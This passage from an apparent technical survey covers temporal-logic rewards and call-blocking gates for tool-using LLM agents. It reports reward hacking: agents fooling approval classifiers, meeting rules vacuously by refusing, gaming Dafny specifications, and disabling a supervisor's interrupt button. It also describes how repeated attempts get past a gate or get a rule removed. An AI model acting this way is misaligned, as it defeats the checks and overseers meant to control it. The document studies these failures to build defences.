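| full benchmark | 360 | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |

These are large gains for a small model trained on 300 tasks. On the full benchmark, the trained model came close to the untrained Gemma-4-31B, which has nearly eight times as many parameters and scored 0.789 for compliance and 50.8% for accuracy.

Part of the gain on the full benchmark came from learning to stop. Training cut the average number of calls per task from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model often cycled through the tools without making progress. This doesn't explain the gains on the shorter tests, where the number of calls hardly changed.

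The results with new tool names are good evidence that the model didn't just memorise names. The evidence that it can handle new procedures is weaker, because the two unseen patterns use the same tools as the training patterns and combine loops and branches that also appear in them. Correct answers on these two patterns rose from 3 of 39 to 18 of 39. On the benchmark, only one pattern had no counterpart in training, and its correct answers rose from about 4 of 30 to 14 of 30.

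Some tasks didn't improve. A benchmark pattern that combines nested loops with branching stayed at 0% correct. On a simpler nested loop, which was among the training patterns, correct answers fell from 6 of 7 to 1 of 7, and compliance fell from 0.956 to 0.560. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the untrained model had passed almost by accident, with very short traces that skipped the loop. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the model's six correct answers, which depend on results it could get only from the tools. With only seven tasks, the drop may also be partly due to chance.

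An average compliance of 0.8 also doesn't show how often the model broke an ordering rule. Most runs could have been perfect and a few very poor, or nearly every run could have broken a rule. For a rule about deleting records, the share of runs with a violation matters more than the average, and the results don't include it.

### What the compliance reward contributed

The paper and its appendices report no run that leaves out the compliance term, so the gains belong to the whole reward. All three parts rose during training:

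| Part of the reward | Start | End | Added to the total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| compliance (half the weight) | 0.511 | 0.770 | 0.13 |
| answer (a quarter) | 0.296 | 0.728 | 0.11 |
| closeness to the reference (a quarter) | 0.301 | 0.782 | 0.12 |

Nearly two thirds of the increase came from the other two parts, closeness and answers. Compliance and closeness also overlap, which makes their contributions even harder to separate. The software derives the compliance checks from the reference trace, and closeness compares the run with that same trace, so both reward the same order of calls. A model trained on closeness and answers alone might have learned just as much.

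The experiment also didn't include a comparison with supervised training, in which the model would learn to imitate the reference traces. Since every task has a reference trace, this would be the obvious alternative, and it would need fewer resources. A temporal rule would have a clearer advantage on tasks where many different traces are acceptable and no single reference exists, but this experiment didn't test such tasks.

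The result therefore shows that a reward containing temporal rules can train a tool-using model, but not that temporal logic was necessary. It provides even less evidence about differentiable rules, since none of the rules had a derivative. In their review of earlier work, Elkoussy and Perez describe temporal logic as a way to check or prune plans and cite no previous use of it as a reward for a language model.

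### Blocking calls with the same rules

The same checks can also act as a gate that inspects each call before it runs. Elkoussy and Perez tried two versions on seven larger models. "Block and warn" rejects a forbidden call with a warning, but lets it through if the model immediately repeats it unchanged. "Soft block" has no such override and ends the run after three violations of the same rule. Each cell gives compliance and the share of correct answers:

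| Model | No gate | Block and warn | Soft block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617, 32.5% | 0.717, 30.0% | 0.623, 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789, 50.8% | 0.961, 91.1% | 0.877, 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874, 43.3% | 0.829, 40.3% | 0.799, 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596, 55.6% | 0.867, 78.6% | 0.530, 32.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909, 98.9% | 0.896, 84.2% | 0.937, 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735, 94.4% | 0.823, 71.1% | 0.739, 64.4% |
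| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831, 82.8% | 0.891, 76.7% | 0.724, 59.7% |

The block and warn gate raised compliance for five of the seven models but lowered accuracy for five. Average accuracy still rose by two points because the other two improved a great deal. The paper's discussion says this gate helps most models on both measures, but this is inconsistent with its own figures. Soft block lowered accuracy for all seven models.

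Results from DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggest a cause. Without a gate, the model answered 94% of tasks correctly but kept the whole sequence in order in only 15% of cases. Much of the order that the checks required was therefore unnecessary for a correct answer, and a gate that enforces it interrupts work that was going well. A rule such as "no deletion before approval" is different, because its purpose is to enforce the order.

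### Agent-C and the price of full compliance

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a stricter gate called Agent-C. Its *Before* predicate, unlike AgentLTL's, is the weak form of "never X until Y". For example, a rule that every deletion must have an earlier approval holds if the agent never deletes anything.

The predicate can also link the two calls. In the paper's customer-service example, the agent may look up an order only after identifying the user who owns it. An engineer could tie each approval to one batch of records in the same way.

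When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and uses a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical formulas, to check whether any continuation could still comply. If none can, Agent-C rejects the call. With an open model, it then deletes the call's tokens and samples again from that point. Commercial services don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with a closed model Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. On retail tasks with Qwen3-8B, resampling from the rejected call used 359 output tokens per model invocation and completed 42% of tasks, compared with 600 tokens and 37% for prompting again.

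Kamath and colleagues prove that every call Agent-C lets through leaves compliance possible. They tested it on simulated customer service, with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. AgentSpec, an earlier system that checks calls against hand-written rules, served as one comparison. Each cell gives the share of runs that complied and the share that both complied and completed the task:

| Task and model | No gate | AgentSpec | Agent-C |
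|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, Qwen3-32B | 37.7%, 25.5% | 84.1%, 37.4% | 100%, 53.3% |
| Airline, Qwen3-32B | 35.3%, 17.3% | 79.3%, 38.7% | 100%, 35.8% |
| Retail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0%, 76.5% | not tested | 100%, 80.5% |
| Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0%, 42.0% | not tested | 100%, 43.5% |
| Retail, GPT-5 | 91.9%, 71.0% | not tested | 100%, 73.6% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 71.3%, 38.0% | not tested | 100%, 42.8% |

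The 100% figures follow from the proof, provided that the formal rules match the written policy. The second figure in each cell is more informative because it shows that strict blocking didn't make the agents less useful. It doesn't show that they completed more tasks, because a run that breaks a rule counts as a failure even if it finishes the task. Without a gate, Qwen3-32B broke a rule in 62% of retail runs, so its second figure could not have been above 38% however many tasks it finished.

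The gate made the largest difference when the simulated customer was trying to cheat. In 17 hostile retail scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request, such as sending a refund to a different payment method, in 29% of cases without a gate and in none with Agent-C.

### Why a blocked agent needs advice

Rejecting a call doesn't advance the task, and an agent that isn't told why the gate rejected the call, or what would make it acceptable, may simply try again. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against a written policy, blocked 50 calls in a row. It repeatedly required a confirmation that the policy didn't require for this task, so even harmless lookups failed. In another task, AgentSpec correctly blocked a business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest economy class, and in 5 runs the agent never booked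 a flight.

MENTOR works out its advice in advance. It treats the rules as a game in which the agent chooses calls and the environment chooses the results. Each position in the game records what the rules still require, much as the automaton's state does. At each position, MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it helps meet an outstanding requirement.

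The "delete" action is unsafe while the database agent waits for approval. If the rules also require the deletion to happen eventually, "ask for approval" is a progressing action. When the agent tries to delete a batch without approval, MENTOR returns the rule that the deletion would break and suggests requesting approval for that batch. A second solver can repair an action's arguments, for example by changing "business" to "economy".

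The following figures are for Qwen3-8B on four groups of tasks, and give the share of single runs that passed the benchmark's compliance test:

| Tasks | No gate | DynaGuard | AgentSpec | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 34% | 71% | 80% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 48% | 47% | 54% | 78% |
| Retail | 31% | 31% | 47% | 53% |
| Airline | 46% | 37% | 51% | 75% |

AgentSpec is the most useful comparison, because Anand and colleagues wrote its rules with the same automated procedure they used for MENTOR's. The advice probably explains much of the gap between the two, but not all of it. MENTOR also uses a language model to interpret tool results written in plain English, while AgentSpec relied on fixed keywords. The larger Qwen3.6-27B did slightly better with AgentSpec than with MENTOR on two of the four groups, perhaps because a more capable model can work out the next step on its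 own.

The exact gaps are also uncertain. Qwen3-8B without a gate passes all five runs on 45% of the Operations tasks in one table and 28% in another.

Advice can make an agent more consistent without making it more capable. On the airline tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 67% of single runs with or without MENTOR, but the share of tasks the model passed on all five runs rose from 55% to 64% with MENTOR. For GPT-5.4 mini, that share rose from 34% to 61%.

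The small Llama 3.1-8B often repeated the rejected call instead of following written advice. For open models, MENTOR can change the probabilities of calls directly. It sets the probabilities of unsafe calls to zero, adds 0.5 to those of calls that make progress, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the database agent would delete with probability 0.5, list more records with 0.3 and ask for approval with 0.2. (A real call takes several tokens, but the principle is the same.) After the change, it never deletes, lists with probability 0.3 and asks with 0.7. If it lists anyway, the bonus for asking doubles at the next step and the probability of asking rises to 0.8. Llama passed all five runs on 9% of the Sneaky Sasquatch tasks with written advice and on 42% with this method.

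### Learning new rules instead of new weights

An agent can also learn from its mistakes without changing its weights. *LogicGuard* (Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo, 2025) uses one language model to act and a second to read the finished traces and write new LTL rules. Most of the rules forbid an action in a certain situation. In the game Minecraft, for example, an agent that already has a wooden pickaxe must not craft another. A checker then enforces the rules in later runs.

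On 100 simulated household tasks, the completion rate rose from 47% to 72%. Part of that gain may come from extra attempts, because the second model reviewed failed tasks for up to two rounds. The paper doesn't report a result for an agent that simply tried again. In Minecraft, the agent found a diamond in all five runs, up from four of five, and the average number of actions fell from 45.5 to 35.8.

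These rules don't guarantee safety, because the system removes a rule if the agent runs into it too often. That is sensible for a rule about pickaxes, which a model may have written badly, but a database agent could also get a rule against unapproved deletions removed by repeatedly attempting them. Block and warn in AgentLTL has a similar weakness, since an agent can get a blocked call through by repeating it.

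### What training could add to a gate

None of these studies gated a model that had also been trained on the rules. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model and gated seven others, so even their results don't show which method works better on the same model.

A gate such as Agent-C can enforce a prohibition in every run, while the trained model averaged only 0.8 on unseen patterns. A prohibition as serious as "never delete until approved" therefore needs a gate even if the model has been trained.

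Training can affect what the model proposes, whereas a gate intervenes only when the agent is about to break a rule. By then, the agent may have built its plan around the forbidden call. A trained database agent could ask for approval early and do other work while it waits. It would also trigger fewer rejections, each of which uses time and tokens. Agent-C's runs with Qwen3-32B took 44% longer on average than runs without a gate, although some of the extra time may have come from longer, more successful conversations.

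Training could also help with duties, which a gate enforces less well than prohibitions. AgentLTL's reward gives credit for required calls, which encourages the model to make them unprompted.

The advice could also become training data. MENTOR already identifies the calls that make progress at each step, and a model such as Llama, which tends to ignore written advice, could be trained to choose those calls. The model would then get feedback on individual calls instead of one score for the whole run. This training wouldn't require a differentiable rule, and none of the four systems uses real-valued robustness.

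## What goes wrong when a rule's score is optimised hard?

A score that grades ordinary behaviour well can still be a poor training target. Training searches many behaviours for the ones with the highest scores, and some of those scores are high only because the score is wrong about them. A harder search finds more of these errors. They arise in four gaps:

- **Smoothed score and exact score.** The smoothed robustness is positive, but the arm's hand is inside the zone.
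- **Average score and probability of compliance.** The average is high, but one run in ten breaks the rule.
- **Predicate and event.** A classifier reports "approval received", but nobody approved anything.
- **Formula and intention.** The trace satisfies the formula in a way that its author didn't want.

Experiments with temporal rules have demonstrated the smoothing gap directly and shown parts of the predicate and intention gaps in small environments. For language-model agents, most of the evidence comes from studies of other kinds of reward.

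### Smoothed score and exact score

Plain log-sum-exp can give a positive score to a trace that breaks an until rule, and an optimiser will steer towards such traces. Suppose the optimiser minimises a robot's effort while keeping the smoothed score at zero or above. A path closer to the forbidden zone usually takes less effort, so the optimiser moves the path towards the zone until the smoothed score reaches zero. If the smoothed score is 5 cm too high at that point, the path goes 5 cm into the zone.

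Damera and colleagues started a simulated wheeled robot on a path that cleared the red disc by 30 cm. With plain log-sum-exp as the constraint, the optimiser returned a path that broke the rule. In their arm test, even the starting motions that broke the rule satisfied the smoothed constraint, so the first updates only reduced effort, and the worst run's exact score fell from −0.10 to −0.15.

The best remedy is a sound score. Checking the exact robustness of the final trace is also worthwhile and takes little computation. Reinforcement learning can avoid the gap between the approximate and exact scores by using the exact score as its reward.

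### Average score and probability of compliance

When runs vary, there are two natural training objectives, which Aksaray and colleagues state as separate problems:

```
maximise  Pr( the trace satisfies the rule )
maximise  E[ robustness of the trace ]
```

A rule's average score and the probability of satisfying it can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose the rule is to stay out of a zone, and each run's score is the agent's smallest distance from the zone, counted as negative if it goes inside. Policy A always passes 10 cm outside. Policy B stays a metre away in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% it overshoots and goes half a metre inside. B has the higher average score, 0.85 m against 0.10 m, even though it breaks the rule in 10% of runs and A never does.

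| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | +0.1 in every run | +1 in 90% of runs, −0.5 in 10% |
| Runs that break the rule | 0% | 10% |
| Average robustness | 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 |
| Average with each score capped at 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04 |

B has the higher average score because its large margins in good runs outweigh its violations. Capping each score at 0.1 before averaging removes the credit for extra margin and reverses the ranking.

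A capped average can't exceed the cap, and it equals the cap only if every run scores at least that much. It also limits how often the policy breaks the rule. A run with a negative score falls short of the cap c by more than c, so Markov's inequality gives:

```
share of runs that break the rule  ≤  (c − average capped score) / c
```

With a cap of 0.1, an average of 0.098 means that at most 2% of runs break the rule. This bound can be loose. For policy B it is 60%, while 10% of runs actually break the rule. Without a cap, the average doesn't limit the share of runs that break the rule, because a few very high scores can offset any number of violations.

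A policy that always complies has to be able to reach the cap, or training can favour one that sometimes breaks the rule. Suppose the best policy that always complies scores 0.05, and another scores 0.1 in 90% of runs but breaks the rule in the rest, scoring −0.01. With a cap of 0.1, the second policy has the higher average, 0.089 against 0.05. With a cap of 0.05, its average falls to 0.044, below the first policy's 0.05. Meng and Fan's training loss, described earlier, amounts to a cap of 0.5. They compared different caps with each other but not with an uncapped average, so the case for capping rests mainly on arithmetic like this.

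Some evidence also favours average robustness. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015) trained a simulated robot to visit a blue and a green region every four time steps. After 1,200 training episodes, the policy trained on average robustness satisfied the rule in every test run, while the policy trained on the probability of satisfaction never did. The probability objective gave no reward for a run that almost satisfied the rule, so the learner had to find a successful run by chance. With unlimited training, the probability objective would have done at least as well.

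Jones and colleagues also offer a proof that, for certain "eventually" rules, the policy with the highest average robustness also has the highest probability of satisfaction. The proof has a gap. It shows that more frequent success raises the average if successful runs keep the same margins, then concludes that a higher average must mean more frequent success. But a higher average can also come from larger margins. Suppose a robot has to reach either of two charging areas. One is 20 cm across, so the robot can get at most 10 cm inside it, but it always gets there. The other is 2 m across, but the robot gets stuck half a metre short of it in 10% of runs. These are policies A and B again, and the example is consistent with the proof's stated assumptions.

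A practical compromise is to train on a capped robustness score, which still gives credit for near misses, and then choose the final policy by its measured violation rate. This takes many test runs, because even 300 runs without a violation show only that the true rate is below 1%, at 95% confidence.

Another option is to maximise the probability that the score exceeds a threshold. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies this to timing by maximising the probability that a run would still satisfy the rule after a delay of a chosen length. This addresses the timing errors that ordinary robustness does not measure.

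### Too much margin on one rule, too little on another

An uncapped score also rewards unnecessary margin. To score 0.5 under strong until, the arm has to stay half a metre from the zone and grip the part with 7.5 newtons, although 5 newtons counts as firm. A policy that maximises the score would learn to take long detours and might crush a fragile part.

A rule that uses weak until can make the arm stop doing its task. Suppose the part lies 20 cm outside the zone and the arm starts a metre away. Fetching the part brings the hand within 20 cm of the zone before it has a grip, so the rule's score is at most 0.2 if the arm then enters the zone. Staying at the start scores 1. Capping the score at 0.1 makes it the same for both behaviours, so the task reward can determine which one the agent learns.

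A required margin has a similar effect to a cap if the optimiser minimises effort instead of maximising robustness, but meeting the margin still takes extra effort. In Damera and colleagues' 40-second arm runs, the final motions took 97–98% of the starting effort with sparsemax and 65–67% with the high-exponent generalised mean, whose motions ended close to the edge of what the rule allows. Slower progress with sparsemax may explain part of the difference, because each run stopped after 100 updates.

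Joining several rules with "and" causes the opposite problem, because the minimum hides every rule except the worst. Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that this makes improvements harder for a learner to find by exploration. It can also lead an optimiser to break a rule that the agent was keeping:

| | Delivery deadline | Zone rule | Minimum | Sum, each capped at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −1 | +0.2 | −1 | −0.9 |
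| After a shortcut through the zone | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −1.5 |

The minimum score improves even though the arm now breaks both rules. With a capped sum, the shortcut scores worse here, but with other numbers, progress on one rule could outweigh a small violation of another. Separate constraints, which Damera and colleagues use, are safer.

### Predicate and event

Everything so far assumes that the margins are correct. In practice, a neural network may estimate the distance to the zone from a camera image, or the probability that a message counts as approval. The optimiser can then raise the score by changing the network's estimate without changing the actual distance or getting actual approval.

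Simply choosing the best-scoring motion from many candidates can select one that breaks the rule but appears to satisfy it. Suppose 1,000 candidate motions all go 10 cm into a forbidden zone, and the estimate of each motion's margin has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 cm. The largest of the 1,000 errors is about 16 cm on average, so the best-scoring motion appears to stay about 6 cm outside the zone, even though a typical error is only half the size of the violation.

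Gradients make the search for a higher score more efficient. With a learned predicate, they pass through the predicate's network. If turning the wrist happens to raise the distance estimate, the gradient will push the policy toward that movement. A database agent could learn to word its requests so that the classifier labels an ambiguous reply as consent.

The most direct evidence comes from work on reward machines, which are automata that issue rewards as they change state. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) tested agents that had to dig up gold and take it to a depot, with only an unreliable estimate of which squares held gold. One approach treated each dig as new evidence, and the trained agent usually exploited errors in the estimate by digging repeatedly in the same square.

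The arithmetic shows why this worked. In a similar example by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, the agent believes with probability 0.6 that a square holds gold, when it actually holds worthless pyrite. If the software treats n digs there as independent, its belief that the agent has gold is:

```
1 − 0.4^n  =  0.60 after one dig,  0.94 after three,  0.99 after five
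```

The digs aren't independent, because the square either holds gold or doesn't. The matrix automaton described earlier would also treat repeated readings of one message as independent if a classifier supplied the probability of approval. A database agent could then move 99% of the automaton's weight to "released" by opening the same ambiguous message five times.

A better method accounts for the link between repeated observations. In the 2022 experiment, a version that used the fact that the same square always gives the same result was much more robust. Li and colleagues go further and train a model to predict the automaton's state directly from the agent's whole history. Their agents still receive the true reward during training, so a mistaken belief can mislead them but isn't itself rewarded. When the classifier also supplies the reward, an agent can increase its reward by fooling the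 classifier.

Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) note in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* that most methods for learning reward machines assume a perfect detector. Their method, which tracks a probability for each automaton state, performed about as well with noisy labels as baselines with hand-written machines. This is good evidence that an agent can cope with noisy sensors, but it doesn't show what happens when an optimiser differentiates through a neural classifier.

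For learned predicates, the closest evidence comes from learned reward models, networks that predict how good an output is. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes how policies exploit features that merely correlate with quality, such as answer length. Averaging several reward models helps only partly because they share systematic errors, as *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes. The auditing paper's method instead looks for signs of exploitation throughout training and feeds them back as a signal. The same approach might work for learned predicates, but these tests didn't involve temporal rules.

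The best remedy is to use a reliable record instead of a learned predicate wherever one exists. An approval system can log who approved which batch, and the agent can't change that log by choosing its words. Where a classifier is unavoidable, engineers should check its errors on traces from the trained policy, because its accuracy on ordinary data doesn't measure the errors that the policy has learned to exploit.

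### Formula and intention: satisfying a rule without using it

A formula can hold for reasons unrelated to its purpose, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. For example, an agent that does nothing satisfies the weak-until rule "never delete until approved".

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) gives a test for whether one part of a rule made a difference to a trace that satisfies it. The test replaces that part with "false" and checks the trace again. If the trace still passes, the part made no difference. In the rule (not X) W Y, where X is a deletion and Y is approval, replacing Y with "false" leaves "always not X". Approval therefore mattered only in runs where the agent received it and then deleted something.

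The vacuity score is the share of compliant runs in which the chosen part of the rule made no difference. Suppose 95 of 100 runs comply, and the agent deletes nothing in 76 of them. The vacuity of "approval" is then 76/95, or 0.8. Despite the 95% compliance rate, the agent waits for approval and then deletes in only 19 runs.

Bacchiani applied the test to a grid world in which the agent had to reach a goal and avoid holes. If it stepped on an optional "act" square, it also had to visit a "reset" square later. Equally good paths existed with and without the "act" square. Each type of reward had 50 training runs, and the comparison was with other policies that did equally well:

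| Reward | Vacuity of "reset" compared with similar policies |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail on the whole rule | 0.24 higher |
| Pass or fail, plus guidance towards satisfying the rule | 0.17 lower |
| Task reward only | 0.07 lower, which could be chance |

The type of reward therefore affected whether agents used the clause, although their success rates were the same. This pattern appeared in only one small environment. In a taxi task, every policy avoided the situation the rule addressed, regardless of which reward it was trained on.

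Avoiding the trigger is sometimes right. For example, a database agent that finds nothing to delete should delete nothing. But a vacuous run, in which the rule is never triggered, provides no evidence about what the agent would do if it needed to delete something. Engineers can add test cases that require a deletion, and pair the prohibition with a rule that requires the agent to finish the task.

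Bacchiani proves that weakening the rule, retraining the agent and seeing whether its behaviour changes can be a misleading test. An agent that always waits for a manager's approval also satisfies the weaker rule "wait for anyone's approval", so it is optimal under both. If training on the two rules produces different agents, the difference may only reflect which of several optimal policies each run happened to reach. Of 4,526 formula parts in 173 published specifications, only 631 passed even a preliminary check for whether weakening them would be a valid test.

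A language model can satisfy a rule vacuously by refusing to answer. One AgentLTL rule requires every file name, identifier and number in the final answer to appear in some tool's output. A refusal contains none of these, so it passes. Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where functions and classes were defined in 16 Python repositories. They compared a default prompt with a strict one that told the models to refuse if they couldn't answer from retrieved evidence alone.

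| Gemma-4-31B | Default prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule, correct answer | 0.0% | 3.4% |
| Follows the rule, no correct answer | 1.6% | 9.7% |

Compliance rose by 11.5 percentage points, but only 3.4 of these came from correct answers. Most of the additional compliant runs were refusals. A prompt caused this rise, and nobody trained the models on the rule. Training that rewarded compliance alone would also let a model comply by refusing, and would reinforce refusals whenever the evidence was hard to find. The remedy is to reward compliance only when the answer is also correct.

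### Formula and intention: weak specifications

A formula may also permit behaviour that its author would reject. For example, one approval satisfies "never delete until approved" for the rest of the run, so a trained agent could learn to request approval for one harmless record at the start and then delete any other record without violating the formula.

The clearest measurements of what goes wrong come from Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove that code meets its specification. Dafny specifications provide the same kind of exact, formal reward as temporal rules, but they state what must hold before and after a piece of code runs, not how an agent must act over time.

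Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs. The average reward on validation tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. (This isn't the share of programs that passed, because programs that compiled but failed verification earned partial credit.) Tan then inspected the outputs for five validation tasks and found two main shortcuts:

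- In one task, the specification required only that the result not be negative. The model returned 0.
- In another, the specification contained a helper function that computed the required area. The model called that function instead of working out the answer.

Both programs met their specifications. The five tasks show how the model gained reward, but they are too few to estimate how much of the increase came from such shortcuts.

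Late in training, the reward on training tasks rose from 0.595 to 0.752 while the validation reward fell from 0.581 to 0.539. Tan interprets this as overfitting to the training tasks. Gaming is a separate problem, and even a rising validation reward couldn't rule it out, because validation used the same kind of specification and a shortcut would also have counted as a success.

To fix this, Tan had another language model grade the specifications and remove tasks that were unfaithful, too revealing or too easy, which left 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On this cleaner set, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and then fell to 9.7% by the end of training. A later system verified 31.1% of held-out tasks, but it used a 30-billion-parameter model and had four attempts per task, so the difference doesn't measure the benefit of any one change. Tan doesn't report how often programs still took shortcuts after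 the filtering.

The problem is worse when the model writes the specification itself. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models working Dafny code and trained them to add specifications that the verifier could prove. When the models were rewarded for passing the verifier, their pass rate rose while the quality of their specifications kept falling. They left out clauses that were hard to prove and wrote trivial ones instead.

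Yan and colleagues added a reward for specifications at least as strong as a reference. The verifier checks two implications:

```
reference precondition   implies   generated precondition
reference precondition and generated postcondition   imply   reference postcondition
```

The new specification must cover every input that the reference covers and guarantee at least as much about the output. Requiring this stopped the decline in quality but slightly lowered the pass rate.

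A similar check would work for temporal rules. Suppose a model proposes "never delete until approved or until an hour has passed". A program can compare this rule's automaton with a reference rule's and search for a trace that only the new rule accepts. Here it would find a run in which the agent waits an hour and deletes without approval. The check requires a trustworthy reference rule, but errors in translating rules from natural language could affect the reference too.

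### Over-optimisation in language-model agents

It is well established that optimising a learned reward too hard can lower true quality. Gao and colleagues (2022) trained language models against a learned reward model and used a second, "gold" reward model as the standard of true quality. As training moved the language models further from their starting point, the first reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

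Newer experiments measure how agents exploit tests and tools. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares closely related models on multi-step tasks with tools to see whether reinforcement learning is associated with more exploits. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites exploit rates from a benchmark of this kind of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the model further trained with reinforcement learning. This suggests that the training increased exploitation, but it is a single comparison within one family of models. *EvalSafetyGap* also warns against combining rates for different behaviours, such as fooling a reward model and tampering with a test.

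An agent can also learn to exploit rewards before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built arithmetic tasks that record separately whether a solution passes the tests and whether it is mathematically correct. A model learned to exploit the tests even when just 1% of the examples it was trained to imitate contained exploits, and the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains an agent on recorded traces should therefore check them for runs that satisfied the rules by a trick.

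*Multi-Reward Hacking* examines cases where the way rewards are combined pushes a model towards unwanted behaviour. AgentLTL's weighted checks carry a similar risk because they can score deleting without approval higher than asking for approval and then stopping. A separate limit on violations of the approval rule would prevent this.

None of these agent measurements used a temporal rule as the reward. Elkoussy and Perez trained a model on such rules but didn't measure gaming, and they leave open how errors in the rules affect training. A program that checks the order of logged tool calls doesn't use a learned reward model, so the kind of error Gao and colleagues measured can enter only through learned predicates or other parts of the reward. The rules can still have loopholes, and the Dafny results suggest that models will find them during training.

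A temporal rule can also close a loophole in the task reward. One of Bacchiani's grid worlds contains a button that stops a supervisor from interrupting the agent. With the task reward alone, the agent pressed the button in 47 of 50 training runs. When it was rewarded for following a rule to reach the goal and never press the button, it avoided the button in all 50 runs.

A common defence against over-optimisation is to penalise the agent for moving too far from the starting model. According to *Multi-Reward Hacking*, earlier work found that penalising changes in the model's action probabilities isn't enough when very large reward errors are too common. A more direct safeguard is to keep some checks out of the reward. For the database agent, a reviewer could compare a sample of deletions with what the approver agreed to. If the compliance score rises while the share of properly approved deletions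 falls, the agent is exploiting the rule, and further training on the same score will probably make the problem worse.

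## What limits the approach for language-model agents on long tasks?

A rule without loopholes can still be hard to train on if an agent makes a thousand tool calls per run and breaks the rule in one run out of a thousand. Better software, more data or a good simulator would remove some of the difficulties, but others come from the nature of the events or from the limits of what a formula over a single trace can express.

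### Events without a distance

An engineer can measure how far the arm's hand is from the zone, but most events in software, such as an approval arriving or data being disclosed, have no comparable distance. Giving them a graded score requires a substitute, such as classifier confidence, token probability or edit distance.

Suppose a classifier reads the approver's messages and estimates the probability that each is an approval. The margin is that probability minus 0.5. "Approved, go ahead" might get a margin of 0.49, and "fine by me, but ask Dana" a margin of 0.05. The margin measures how confident the classifier is, not how close the approver came to agreeing. The guarantee about disturbances also becomes much less useful. For the second message, the verdict stays the same if the probability changes by less than 0.05, but changing one word of the message could change the probability by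 far more.

Minima also combine probabilities badly. If an agent needs three approvals and each message has a 0.9 chance of being a real one, the minimum is 0.9. The chance that all three are real is only 0.73 if they are independent. (An agent can also learn to exploit the classifier's errors, as described above.)

The local logic loss uses the probability that the language model gives to a forbidden call, which is differentiable. This probability is a property of the model rather than the trace, so two models can produce identical logs even if one of them gave a high probability to deleting the records at step three. Using the model's probabilities also works only for the half of the rule about the forbidden call, because the model's probability for "approved" is just a prediction of what someone else will write.

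Edit distance is the smallest number of calls one would have to insert, remove or replace to change the verdict, so fewer edits are guaranteed to leave it unchanged. For rules of the form "never X until Y", such as no deletion until approval, the distance is always 1. Inserting an approval at the start repairs any trace that breaks the rule, and inserting a deletion at the start breaks any trace that keeps it. With a minus sign for violations, the score is always +1 or −1, the same as for true-or-false predicates.

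An engineer could disallow inserted approvals, since the agent doesn't control them. The distance would then be the number of deletion calls made before approval. But a single call that empties the database would count as a smaller violation than two calls that each delete a test record.

Most rules about tool calls don't need a margin, though. Checking a rule against a typed log of tool calls, like AgentLTL's, gives an exact pass or fail, which is enough for a policy gradient or a gate. Kamath and colleagues also let the checker query the tools' state. In their refund example, it compares the proposed payment method with the one stored for the order, because the stored method may not appear in any earlier call. Some logged quantities also have natural margins, such as the amount by which a refund stays below a limit.

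"Data disclosed" is harder because it depends on what a text means. Elkoussy and Perez compared two tests of whether the answers in their Python experiment rested on retrieved evidence. An exact test on names and numbers accepted 20.9% of answers, while a language model acting as judge accepted 6.4%. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but at those acceptance rates they would agree on about 75% by chance. Elkoussy and Perez interpret passing the exact test as a necessary condition for the judge's approval, but their figures imply that the exact test rejected more than half of the answers the judge accepted. The choice of test can therefore largely determine the verdict for predicates about meaning.

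The lack of a natural distance is a fundamental limit, but mainly for methods that differentiate the score. Every method has the problem of deciding what a text discloses.

### Tools and people can't be differentiated or rewound

Even a perfect simulator of a database would give no useful gradient, because a database's replies change in jumps. A policy gradient doesn't need the derivative of those replies, but the noise in its estimate grows with the length of the task. If a run has 1,000 calls of 200 tokens each, a single score multiplies 200,000 gradient terms, one for each token.

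The automaton can reduce this noise because it identifies the call that broke the rule. If call 40 broke it, the training software can apply the penalty there and exclude the 960 later calls, which can't have caused the violation. The first 40 calls still share the penalty, although perhaps only two or three contributed.

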